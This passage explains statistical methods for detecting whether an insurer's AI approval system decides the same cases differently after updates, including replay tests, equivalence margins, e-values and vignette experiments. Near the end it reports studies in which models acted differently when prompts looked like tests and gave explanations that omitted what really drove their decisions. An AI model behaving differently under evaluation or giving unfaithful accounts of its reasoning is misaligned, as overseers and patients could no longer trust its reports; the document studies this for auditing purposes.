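A detected change in the model may leave every decision as it was. For one of the 37 suspected changes, at the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same, so the change seems to have been a superficial one in how the software turned tokens into text. The size of a change is also a weak guide to its effect. When Gao and her coauthors compared endpoints on programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. An update could alter the wording of every assessment at Larkfield without moving any request across the routing threshold or changing any reviewer's decision.

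Larkfield's criteria can also change while the model stays the same. When its engineer told the model to treat outdated records as missing, Mrs. Dunne's chance of approval fell from 72% to 20%. A monitor that sent the letter "x" straight to the vendor would have missed this change, because its request contained neither the new instruction nor her file. It would also have missed the new edition of the memo on support at home. Sending the test questions through Larkfield's whole system might reveal such edits, but a change in the prompt, the documents or the model could then trigger the alarm. To find out whether patients like Mrs. Dunne are now less likely to be approved, Larkfield has to compare decisions on the same cases.

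## Testing whether the same cases still get the same decisions

A replay test makes this comparison. Suppose Larkfield plans to replace its March configuration with a new one in April. Its engineers would take these steps:

1. Choose the cases, for example 2,000 requests from the past year.
2. Freeze the facts of each case as they stood when the request arrived.
3. Run every case several times through the old configuration and several times through the new one.
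4. Count the flips between the two configurations, keeping flips to denial apart from flips to approval.
5. Count the flips between repeated runs of the same configuration, which show how often decisions change by chance.
6. Compare the difference with an equivalence margin that someone set before the test.

Larkfield has to replay the original request date along with the saved file. Mrs. Dunne's therapy note was 40 hours old on the day of her request. If the software calculates a note's age from the current date, the note will be weeks old in the replay. Both configurations will then reject it, and the test will miss the change from a three-day limit to a one-day limit.

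The test should let each configuration search its own document store, because a new memo on support at home is part of what changed. Freezing the retrieved documents helps later, when engineers want to find which component caused a decision to change. *Chronicle* (2026) calls this cut-point replay, in which new code runs at chosen steps and the software supplies recorded results for the rest.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of cases whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. Larkfield would have to add its routing threshold and its reviewers' instructions to that list. Human review is the hardest step to replay, because reviewers may remember cases they have already decided. Larkfield could replay the automated steps on all 2,000 cases, then give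 a sample of those that need human review to two groups of reviewers who haven't seen them before. Each group would see the assessments from only one configuration.

### Flips that happen by chance

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then reran it with the same setup, with different software, and on different hardware. None of this should have affected the answers, but 1.3% to 2.8% of them changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

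Comparing the flip rate between the old and new configurations with the flip rate between two runs of the old one can miss a change in how a case is decided. Suppose the old configuration approves a patient's request half the time and the new one always denies it. Two runs of the old configuration disagree 50% of the time, and so do one old run and one new run. The flip rates match, although the patient's chance of approval has fallen from 50% to zero.

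Running the new configuration against itself as well solves this problem. If $p$ and $q$ are a patient's chances of approval under the old and new configurations, and the runs are independent, then

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{flips between configurations}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{average flips within each}} = (p-q)^2$$

The excess is zero only if the chance of approval is the same under the old and new configurations. Mrs. Dunne's chance fell from 72% to 20%, so old and new runs disagree 63% of the time, while runs of the same configuration disagree 36% of the time on average, an excess of 27 points. The excess equals the square of the change in the chance of approval, so small shifts produce very little of it. If a patient's chance falls from 60% to 50%, the excess is only one point.

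It takes many runs to establish that a model now decides a particular case differently. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a change as reliable only if it was statistically significant and moved the chance of a right answer by at least 20 points. Across three upgrades and three sets of questions, they found 457 reliable changes, some for the better and some for the worse. Even where the average score rose, the newer model did reliably worse on 4% to 8% of questions.

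Xu and Wu then looked at what a single run of each model would have shown. Only 87 of the 202 reliable declines appeared as a change from right to wrong, and only half of the 175 such changes in the single runs were reliable declines. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found much the same with two versions of a small Llama model. Single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were noise.

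Even ten runs per configuration can be too few to show a change for one patient. If the old configuration approves Mrs. Dunne's request 7 times in 10 and the new one 2 times in 10, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most analysts would not call significant. Larkfield doesn't need certainty about each patient to judge the system as a whole, and testing more cases is usually more useful for that than running the same cases more times.

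### Measuring the net shift

Suppose Larkfield compares one run of each configuration on its 2,000 cases and gets these results:

| | New configuration approves | New configuration denies |
|---|---|---|
| Old configuration approved | 1,740 | 60 |
| Old configuration denied | 20 | 180 |

Denials rise from 200 to 240, or from 10% to 12%, a net shift of 2 points. A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 shows whether chance could explain it. The test uses only the cases that flipped. With $b$ flips to denial and $c$ flips to approval, the statistic is

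$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20$$

If the configurations were the same, random flips would go in both directions equally often, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 20 or more would occur about eight times in a million, so the new configuration is almost certainly stricter.

The same test is much less useful for showing that nothing changed. Suppose Larkfield had tested only 100 cases and flips had occurred at the same rates, with three to denial and one to approval. The statistic would be 1, which is far from significant, but the data would be compatible with anything from a small drop in denials to a rise of about 5 percentage points. A deployer that wanted to report no significant change could do so by testing too few cases.

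An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the shift is at least as large as the margin $\delta$ unless the deployer has enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a shift of $+\delta$ or more and one against a shift of $-\delta$ or less. With a 5% error rate for each, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

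With the variance formula that Kübler and colleagues give for paired cases, the standard error of the net shift is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 + 0.01 - (0.03-0.01)^2}{2000}} \approx 0.0045$$

where 0.03 and 0.01 are the shares of cases that flipped to denial and to approval. The 90% interval is $2 \pm 1.645 \times 0.445$ points, or about 1.3 to 2.7 points. Equivalence fails at a margin of 1 point. In fact, the whole interval is above 1, so the test shows a material change. Equivalence holds at a margin of 3 points. At 2 points the result is inconclusive, because the interval extends to both sides of the margin.

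Using the same cases for both configurations makes the test much more precise. If Larkfield had drawn a separate sample of 2,000 requests for each configuration and found the same two denial rates, the interval for the difference would have been about 0.4 to 3.6 points, too wide to show equivalence even with a margin of 3 points.

A shift can therefore be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) classifies its comparisons as equivalent, different or inconclusive, and checks for equivalence first. Under that rule, Larkfield's result would count as equivalent at a 3-point margin, despite a McNemar statistic of 20. In one of the five updates of AI essay graders that Sunkavalli studied, the change in agreement with human graders was not significant but also failed the equivalence test, so the result was inconclusive.

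If 40 cases flip to denial and 40 to approval, the net shift is zero, with an interval of about ±0.7 points. Larkfield would pass at a 1-point margin even though 4% of patients got a different decision. It therefore needs a second margin that limits how many decisions flip beyond the number expected by chance.

The other choice is between testing for equivalence and testing for non-inferiority, which only requires that the new system not be worse than the old one by more than the margin. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), which compares AI judges with human annotators, better models passed 98.4% of the time under a non-inferiority rule and 3.0% under an equivalence rule, because an equivalence rule also counts an improvement as a difference. A non-inferiority test is the right one for a vendor's promise that a model is "no worse", but an insurer that tells a hospital its criteria have not changed needs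 an equivalence test.

### When no decision flips

Suppose Larkfield replays 300 independent cases and none of them flips. If the true flip rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

So a true flip rate of about 1% would still produce no flips in one test out of twenty. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. For an insurer with a million requests a year, a 1% flip rate would mean 10,000 changed decisions. Larkfield would need about 3,000 cases without a flip to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

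The rule assumes independent cases. Running 30 files ten times each gives 300 results from only 30 patients, and testing 300 hip-fracture requests shows little about how the system handles requests after a stroke.

### Who should set the margin

Larkfield's worked example passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 1, so whoever sets the margin largely decides the outcome. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) advises setting the margin before seeing the data, basing it on the smallest difference that matters in practice, and making it smaller where a wrong action is much worse than a review. Wrongly denying a nursing stay is clearly such a case. A deployer could also use unequal margins, such as 1 point for extra denials and 3 for extra approvals.

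A margin chosen after seeing the data can be made to fit almost any result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that it chose its 3-point margin this way, which weakens its equivalence results. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a 5-point margin in advance for 635 rules. A setup based on GPT-5.3-chat passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while the best one based on GPT-4.1 failed and would have needed a 12-point margin to pass.

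Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, object to fixed margins altogether. Regulators of clinical trials require researchers to set a margin in advance, but Koobs and Koning argue that people can rarely justify their choice objectively. They would instead report the upper limit that the data support. Larkfield would state that denials rose by less than 2.7 points, and the hospital, the regulator and the insurer could each decide whether that was acceptable. Critics answer that the data will always pass a test whose limit was calculated from them, so passing can't confirm anything.

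Both numbers are useful in a dispute like Larkfield's. The reported limit shows how large the change might be, and setting a margin in advance prevents the insurer from deciding afterwards that 2.7 points is small. Larkfield should not set the margin alone, because it gains from a wide one. A regulator could set it after hearing from providers and patients, ideally as a share of current denials. At the 7.7% denial rate in Medicare Advantage, a rise of 3 points would mean 39% more denials, which most patients would consider material. This does not settle whether a court would treat such an error as harmless.

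The margin also determines how many cases the test needs. If 4% of cases flip, evenly in both directions, 2,000 cases give an interval of ±0.7 points. A half-point margin would need more than 4,300 cases even if the observed net shift were zero.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample of recent requests is the only simple way to estimate how many patients a change affects. But most requests are easy and will get the same decision under almost any configuration. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping cases that are unlikely to flip, since they add cost without helping to detect a change. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on a large set of questions and dropped the nearly half that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still contained 86% of the flips caused by one later change to the model and 89% of those caused by another.

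The missing 11% to 14% could matter a lot. Larkfield's old configuration consistently accepted two-day-old therapy notes, so it would have approved strong requests with such notes in all ten runs. This screening would have removed those requests, and the test could have missed the new one-day limit. A set of close calls should supplement a random sample, not replace it.

Results from close calls also need to be weighted by their share of all requests. If close calls are 10% of requests and their denial rate rises by 15 points, while the rate for all other requests rises by 0.2 points, the overall rise is $0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \approx 1.7$ points. Without weighting, a specially chosen set can overstate or understate the overall change. When Zhang and Yang compared versions of AI judges, the new Gemma model looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a small constructed set but only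 0.11 stricter on a wider pool. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the constructed set showed a smaller shift than the pool, 0.45 compared with 0.73.

Larkfield should also report results for groups of related cases, such as hip fractures or requests with two-day-old notes. *CASPER* (2026) calls such groups slices and builds on an earlier argument that they are the right level for judging a change, because a single case is too noisy and a total is too coarse. Cacioli's results support this. Llama 3.1 was better overall than Llama 3 but worse at physics, and Qwen 3 was better overall than Qwen 2.5 but worse at law.

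### Pairs that differ in one fact

An evaluator can test a single rule by writing two cases that differ only in one fact, which should reverse the decision. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) is a large benchmark of this kind for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a probability. Its core has 7,800 invented cases in 13 families. In one family, the model reads a numbered policy with exceptions and must approve, deny or escalate a request. A program generated each case and computed the answer, a separately written program checked the answer, and at least two people screened every case.

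In most families, the cases come in groups that differ only in a decisive detail. For example, a buyer wants the price plus shipping to be less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The offer qualifies if shipping is 24.03 kronor, which makes the total 500.83, but not if it is 24.05, which makes the total 500.85. The model Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. It accepted both, so it got half the cases right without applying the limit.

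The benchmark therefore counts a group as correct only if the model gets every case in it right. Guessing would get 16.1% of groups right. The table shows four of the 40 decision models. The last column gives each model's score on 35 older public test sets, with zero as chance level.

| Model | Single cases right | Whole groups right | Public test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-27B AutoThink | 94.0% | 86.9% | 58.9 |
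| Perplexity Decider | 83.4% | 70.1% | 57.0 |
| JEV-27B | 70.3% | 44.2% | 54.4 |
| Clef 27B | 60.0% | 24.9% | 52.4 |

Models that look similar on the public tests differ widely on whole groups. Nineteen of the 40 models did worse than guessing, in some cases because they couldn't accept long inputs. Perplexity Decider gave the higher probability to the right case in 92.3% of 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, but got both cases right in only 74.1%. When it failed to get both right, its probabilities had usually moved in the right direction without crossing the 0.5 cutoff. The same could happen at Larkfield if an older note lowered a patient's score but left it above the routing threshold.

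Rules about time were especially hard. When the cases in a group differed only in the current time, four models that answer in a single pass got no group fully right. AutoThink, which can reason before it answers, got 85% of them right. An insurer whose criteria require "recent" records should test its system on cases like these.

A second run of AutoThink also shows why a replay test has to count how many answers change. Its score on whole groups rose only from 86.9% to 87.2%, but 5.6% of its individual answers changed.

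AutoThink, which leads the table in *DecisionPivot*, was built by the same team, so an independent replication would be valuable. The cases are invented and tidier than hospital records. The benchmark also compares different models at one time rather than successive versions of one system, but a deployer can easily adapt the design. Larkfield could submit two pairs of Mrs. Dunne's file, the first with notes 23 and 25 hours old and the second with notes 71 and 73 hours old. Only the second pair should get different decisions under the old configuration, which had a three-day limit, and only the first pair should under the new one. Measuring how much weight each fact carries takes a larger experiment, the vignette test.

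Someone also has to confirm that the changed fact should matter. For their study of AI resume screening, Roy and colleagues had fifteen experts check which candidate in each pair of resumes was better qualified.

### Testing after every release

Larkfield might release a new configuration every few weeks. Over 20 harmless releases, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

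Small changes can also add up. If each monthly release raises the denial rate by 0.8 percentage points, each could pass a test that allows a 1-point increase over the previous release, given enough cases. After a year, the denial rate would be almost 10 points higher. Each release therefore needs to be compared with a fixed starting configuration as well as with the previous release.

E-values allow repeated testing without a growing risk of false alarms. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as a gambler's winnings from betting against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that flips to denial are no more likely than flips to approval. The gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets half the current sum that the next flip will be to denial. A flip to denial multiplies the sum by 1.5, and a flip to approval by 0.5.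 If both are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that the sum ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often Larkfield checks.

Suppose the April release produces six flips to denial and one to approval. The e-value is $1.5^6 \times 0.5 \approx 5.7$, which is suggestive but below the threshold of 20. The May release, tested on fresh cases, produces five flips to denial and one to approval, for an e-value of $1.5^5 \times 0.5 \approx 3.8$. Multiplying the two gives 21.6, which passes the threshold, although neither release's result would have been significant in an ordinary test. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that multiplying independent e-values gives a valid e-value, whereas multiplying p-values generally doesn't give a valid p-value. The 60 and 20 flips in the earlier example would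 give an e-value of about 35,000.

Larkfield can easily make its results dependent on each other by saving a single run of the old configuration and comparing every release with it, because any lucky approvals in that run will keep turning up as flips to denial. It should save several runs of each case and use fresh cases where possible. Koobs and Koning point out that when results depend on each other, averaging e-values is still valid, but multiplying them is not.

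This bet can reveal a shift but can't show that the system is stable. To show stability, Larkfield can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid together however often someone checks them. Larkfield can declare equivalence as soon as an interval fits inside the margin. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so the test needs more cases.

Li applied e-values to the fixed set of human-labeled items when the AI judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs, while an older method that Li had tuned to keep false alarms rare detected it in only 8%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose new cases based on earlier results. An investigator who noticed two denials over old therapy notes could look for more such cases without invalidating the test.

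### Stale cases, tuning and shifting reference answers

Test cases go out of date. A set from 2025 won't include treatments introduced in 2026, and an update may change decisions only for those treatments. Larkfield can replace some of the cases each quarter, but it must run the new cases through the old configuration while the old model is still available.

Engineers can also tune a system to its test, even without meaning to. An edit that shifts denials by exactly the margin should fail, but it will still pass 5% of the time. If engineers try ten such edits and keep any that pass, they have about a 40% chance of keeping at least one. Repeated attempts on the same cases can also produce a prompt that suits those 2,000 files and no others. A second set of cases, which the engineers never see and Larkfield uses only for the final check, protects against both problems. Generated cases help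 too, because a program can supply new ones. Zhuang and colleagues produced 4,200 fresh cases after their first evaluation, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

To show that a flip was an improvement, Larkfield needs a reference, usually a panel of physicians, and the panel's standard can drift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of people who grade the output of language models, Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade, but grading leads them to revise those criteria.

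A change in the panel's judgments can look like a change in the system. Suppose the panel would approve 60 of 100 requests with two-day-old notes this year and only 50 next year. A system that approves all 100 both times will appear to fall from 60% to 50% accuracy on these requests, even though it hasn't changed. Li's method can make the same error because it treats the human labels as fixed. If the people who wrote them would now answer differently, the method can show that the judge still follows the old standard, but not that the standard is still right.

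Some reference answers were wrong from the start. Xiao and Cai found that the program that produced the official answers to one set of tax questions left out an instruction to enter zero when a result is negative. In one case, this turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 official answers, so a system's score could have risen or fallen even if its responses stayed the same.

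Larkfield can check its panel by mixing some old cases, unmarked, into each new batch. If the physicians now decide them differently, the panel's standard has changed. A single panel should then judge the old and new configurations' decisions together, without knowing which configuration made each one, so that it applies the same standard to both.

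## Finding out which criterion changed

A replay test might show Larkfield that 60 requests changed from approval to denial, but not which fact now counts against those patients. It could be the age of their therapy notes, a relative who lives nearby, or something that should not matter, such as the cost of the facility. Psychologists have studied the same problem in human experts since the 1950s. A clinician can judge hundreds of patients without being able to explain the rule they follow, so researchers learned to infer the rule from the judgments.

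### Policy capturing

Psychologists call this method judgment analysis or policy capturing. The researcher lists the facts in each case, collects many decisions from one person, and fits an equation that predicts the decisions from the facts. The weight on each fact estimates how much it influences that person's decisions.

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from an inkblot test. Hammond fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of half of the patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other half. The median correlation between predictions and judgments was 0.85. The analysis also showed that some clinicians relied on features of the test that were poor guides to intelligence, while others neglected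 useful ones.

*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a similar study of physicians, points out that an accurate equation doesn't prove that a clinician was adding up weighted facts in her head. This matters less for drift, because the applied criteria are defined as the rule that best describes the decisions, however the system reaches them.

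Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, applied policy capturing to language models. In one study, they coded 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights as 45 yes-or-no facts, had ten models decide the cases, and compared the weight each model gave the facts with the weight the court gave them. In another, five models rated loan applicants as good or bad risks. On a balanced set of 600 applicants, the models' accuracy was similar, between 44% and 54%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good. A lender that replaced one with the other and checked only accuracy would have missed this change.

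### A vignette test for Larkfield

Larkfield's archive is a poor basis for this analysis because facts in real files tend to occur together. If patients who live alone also tend to have older therapy notes, an equation can't easily separate the effects of the two facts. A vignette test avoids this problem by using invented cases that combine the facts systematically. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) cites an experiment in which five facts about job applicants each took one of two values, giving $2^5 = 32$ fictional applicants.

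Larkfield could vary eight facts: one for each criterion, plus the facility's cost, the type of facility and the patient's age. With two values for each fact, that makes $2^8 = 256$ vignettes. The fact for each criterion should have a stronger and a weaker version, both of which a reasonable reviewer might accept. For example, the therapy note is either 10 or 40 hours old. If half the vignettes clearly failed each criterion, the system should deny all but 8 of the 256, and the results would show little about how it weighs the criteria.

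The software then decides each vignette 20 times under each configuration. Reviewers could not read that many invented files, so the main test counts automatic approvals, and reviewers decide only a sample. The usual statistical model for such data is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \gamma V + \sum_{k=1}^{8}\beta_k x_k + \sum_{k=1}^{8}\delta_k V x_k$$

where $p$ is the probability of approval and $V$ is 0 for the old configuration and 1 for the new one. Each $x_k$ is ½ for one version of fact $k$ and −½ for the other. The coefficient $\gamma$ captures a change in general leniency, $\beta_k$ is the old weight of fact $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the change in that weight. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses the same kind of model to measure how the effects of four prompt features change between two sets of instructions. It also allows for the fact that answers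 to the same question resemble each other, as Larkfield should for repeated runs of one vignette.

But the size of $\delta_k$ can be misleading. A logistic coefficient measures a fact's effect relative to everything else that makes decisions vary, and that other variation can differ between versions. Suppose that under the old version a fresh therapy note raises the approval rate from 40% to 60%, for hip fractures and general weakness alike. The new version favors hip fractures, so a fresh note raises approval from 70% to 90% for hip fractures and from 10% to 30% for general weakness. The note still adds 20 percentage points in both groups, but its coefficient has risen from 0.81 to 1.35.

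Larkfield should therefore compare approval rates. For each configuration $c$, the effect of fact $k$ is

$$\Delta_k(c) = \bar{f}_c(\text{first version of } k) - \bar{f}_c(\text{second version of } k)$$

where each $\bar{f}_c$ is the average approval rate over the 128 vignettes with that version. The number of interest is $\Delta_k(c') - \Delta_k(c)$, the change in the effect. The invented results below are for a switch to a new model version, in percentage points.

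| Fact varied | Old effect | New effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs steady for three days, not one | +16 | +15 | −1 |
| Order lists specific therapy goals, not general ones | +18 | +18 | 0 |
| Therapy needed seven days a week, not five | +12 | +13 | +1 |
| No relatives nearby, not a daughter ten minutes away | +26 | +8 | −18 |
| Therapy note 10 hours old, not 40 | +8 | +26 | +18 |
| Facility charges $450 a day, not $650 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
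| Facility is part of a hospital, not freestanding | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Patient is 71, not 84 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| **Overall approval rate** | **55%** | **55%** | **0** |

The overall approval rate hasn't changed, but care at home and recent records have swapped weights. If their effects are additive, the chance of approval, averaged over the other facts, has fallen from 64% to 46% for a patient with no relatives nearby and a 40-hour-old note, and risen from 46% to 64% for a patient with a daughter nearby and a fresh note.

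With this many runs, the margin of error on each change is at most about 4 points, so the two large changes are real and the others could be chance. Because Larkfield is testing eight facts at once, it should use a stricter cutoff than usual or name in advance the facts whose effects it expects to change. A large effect of cost would be a problem even if it was the same under both configurations.

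Approval rates have a weakness of their own. If a new version approved 95% of the vignettes, no fact could raise approval much, and all eight effects would shrink even if their relative importance stayed the same. Weller and Barkett avoid this by comparing only the proportions between the weights. If $a$ and $b$ are the lists of weights for two decision-makers, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

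which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lists have nothing in common. But a single summary number can hide a lot. For the old and new effects in the table it is about 0.78, not far below the 0.82 to 0.84 of the three models closest to the human rights court, even though two criteria have traded places.

Larkfield should also analyze the model's scores, because a score can change without crossing the routing threshold. Roy and colleagues tested whether AI resume screeners gave all of a job's required qualifications equal weight. They detected unequal weights in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model when they used scores from 0 to 100, but in only 15 when they used yes-or-no decisions. In one job, removing three required qualifications lowered a model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

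### One-fact edits to real cases

Larkfield can also test real files. For each of the 60 requests that changed from approval to denial, an engineer changes one fact at a time and runs the edited file through the new configuration. If a 10-hour-old therapy note restores approval in 45 files and removing the mention of a nearby relative restores it in 3, the records criterion is the likely cause. The engineer can run the same edited files through the old configuration to check whether the fact mattered before the update.

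Testing one edit at a time fails when two facts would each cause a denial on their own. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from the federal rules for public housing. One rule bars applicants with net assets above $100,000, and another bars those who own a home suitable for them to live in. For a family to which both rules apply, lowering the assets alone doesn't change the denial, and neither does selling the home if the assets stay above the limit. Someone who tested each edit separately would wrongly conclude that neither fact mattered.

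Such cases may be common. Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid, into programs and checked every possible combination of facts. In six of the seven, when a denial had two or more independent reasons, fixing only one was almost never enough. The check counted every combination equally, so it doesn't show how many real applicants are in this position.

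Larkfield can deal with this by editing facts in pairs. Or it can start from a file that the new configuration approves and weaken one fact at a time, so that each fact that is enough to cause a denial shows up separately.

### When these tests mislead

Combining facts freely can produce implausible patients. A vignette might describe someone who needs therapy seven days a week but whose order lists only general goals. A hospital would rarely write such an order, and a model's response to it may not carry over to ordinary files. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an existing method for editing single facts produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients. They instead searched real datasets for pairs of records that differed in at most two facts. Larkfield could do the same with its archive, although it would find few pairs for rare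 combinations.

People also judge written cases differently from realistic ones. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, nurses gave heart rate too much weight in written scenarios but weighted it more appropriately in a realistic clinical simulator. This is a reason for Larkfield to write the vignettes in the untidy style of hospital records and to check the main findings with edited versions of real files.

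The test should also ask the system for the same judgment it makes in live use. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* reports that family doctors in Ireland gave more weight to mobility and current pain when judging the severity of a patient's back pain, and more weight to motivation when judging the risk of future disability. The patient descriptions contained the same kinds of facts, so the difference came from the question. A vignette prompt that asks "how strong is this request?" may therefore not reveal the weights the system uses when it approves or denies requests.

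The effects of facts that occur together are hardest to separate when an analyst uses past decisions instead of vignettes. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for weights in raw units, meaning the expected change in a rating per unit of a fact, because these should stay the same when the correlations among facts change. Such weights are useful for comparing two periods with different patients. But if two facts almost never occur separately, the weights can't show which one mattered, whatever units are used.

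Averages can also hide interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose a fresh therapy note used to add 20 points to the approval rate at any age, and now adds 40 points for the 84-year-old and nothing for the 71-year-old. The average effect is still 20 points, so a table of each fact's average effect would show no change, although the system now applies the records criterion differently by age. Larkfield can add pairs of facts to its model to check for interactions. But eight facts make 28 pairs, and at the 5% level one or two will look significant by chance.

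In their study of past cases, Yao and colleagues changed the recorded outcomes in one set of near-copies from denial to approval. The change had almost no average effect on Claude Opus 5.5, but it made the model more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

Finally, a model may behave differently if a prompt looks like a test. Many audits for racial bias put the same profile under several names in one prompt, which makes the purpose obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran also used a disguised design, in which each prompt contained four profiles of different quality. Across all the prompts, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position, so they could estimate the effect of race even though no single prompt looked like an audit. Larkfield's system reads one file at a time, which already hides the comparison, but 256 files with the same phrasing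 could still look artificial.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Reading the model's explanations would take much less work than running thousands of vignettes. Larkfield's model already writes a short assessment of each criterion, and it would be a useful lead if old records came up twice as often in the April assessments as in the March ones. But *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the decision, and an unsound one cites something that did not.

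*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that studies usually find that human judges, too, know only partly how much weight they give each criterion. It also notes that a mismatch between the weights they state and the decisions they make can come from inconsistent judgments or from the researcher's choice of facts.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether small language models from four families could identify the attribute that most influenced their choices. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and then said which attribute had mattered most. Neither option was better on all four. A logistic regression fitted to each model's choices on 400 problems correctly predicted 80% of the choices on 100 new ones, but the models named the attribute with the most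 influence in the regression only 61% of the time.

Some of these mismatches were close calls. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases when the top two attributes were nearly equal in influence, compared with 11% when one was clearly ahead. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni also tested which had more effect by deleting each from the prompt. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated one. The stated attributes therefore often influenced the choice, but were not usually the strongest influence.

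Explanations seem to be worst at revealing influences that should not count. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare texts labeled with their source or date. The labels shifted the verdicts, but the justifications never mentioned them and cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. These models are old, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes similar results for reasoning models, which seldom mentioned hints that had influenced them.

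The refund request about ten minutes of hot water shows what this could look like at an insurer. When given three weak past cases recorded as approved, DeepSeek approved the refund and wrote that the hot water was "a special amenity that does not function". It denied the refund when given three stronger past cases with no recorded outcomes, and called the same problem "a minor inconvenience". Both reasons, as Yao and colleagues quote them, rely on the policy's wording and not on the past cases that had changed the decision. Someone who read only one of the letters would have no reason to suspect that the document store had affected the decision.

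Asking a model about its weights is no more reliable. In Weller and Barkett's loan study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the fitted weights showed that the models on average relied on it less than the bank had.

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence in favor of explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. They gave other models a tested model's decision on one case, with or without its explanation, and had them predict its decision on the second. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the tested model. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had reached the same decision, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decision-making that other models lack.

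Even so, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve. Explanations can therefore help an analyst hypothesize how a system usually decides, but they can't establish why it denied a particular patient.

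A true reason may also not be enough to help someone reverse a denial. Arunkumar V collected explanations from 20 models for denials with several possible reasons. Among the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% cited changes that would still have left the person denied. The strongest commercial models did much better, identifying a workable change in 92% to 99% of these denials. But advice that works under the current configuration doesn't show whether it would have worked a month earlier.

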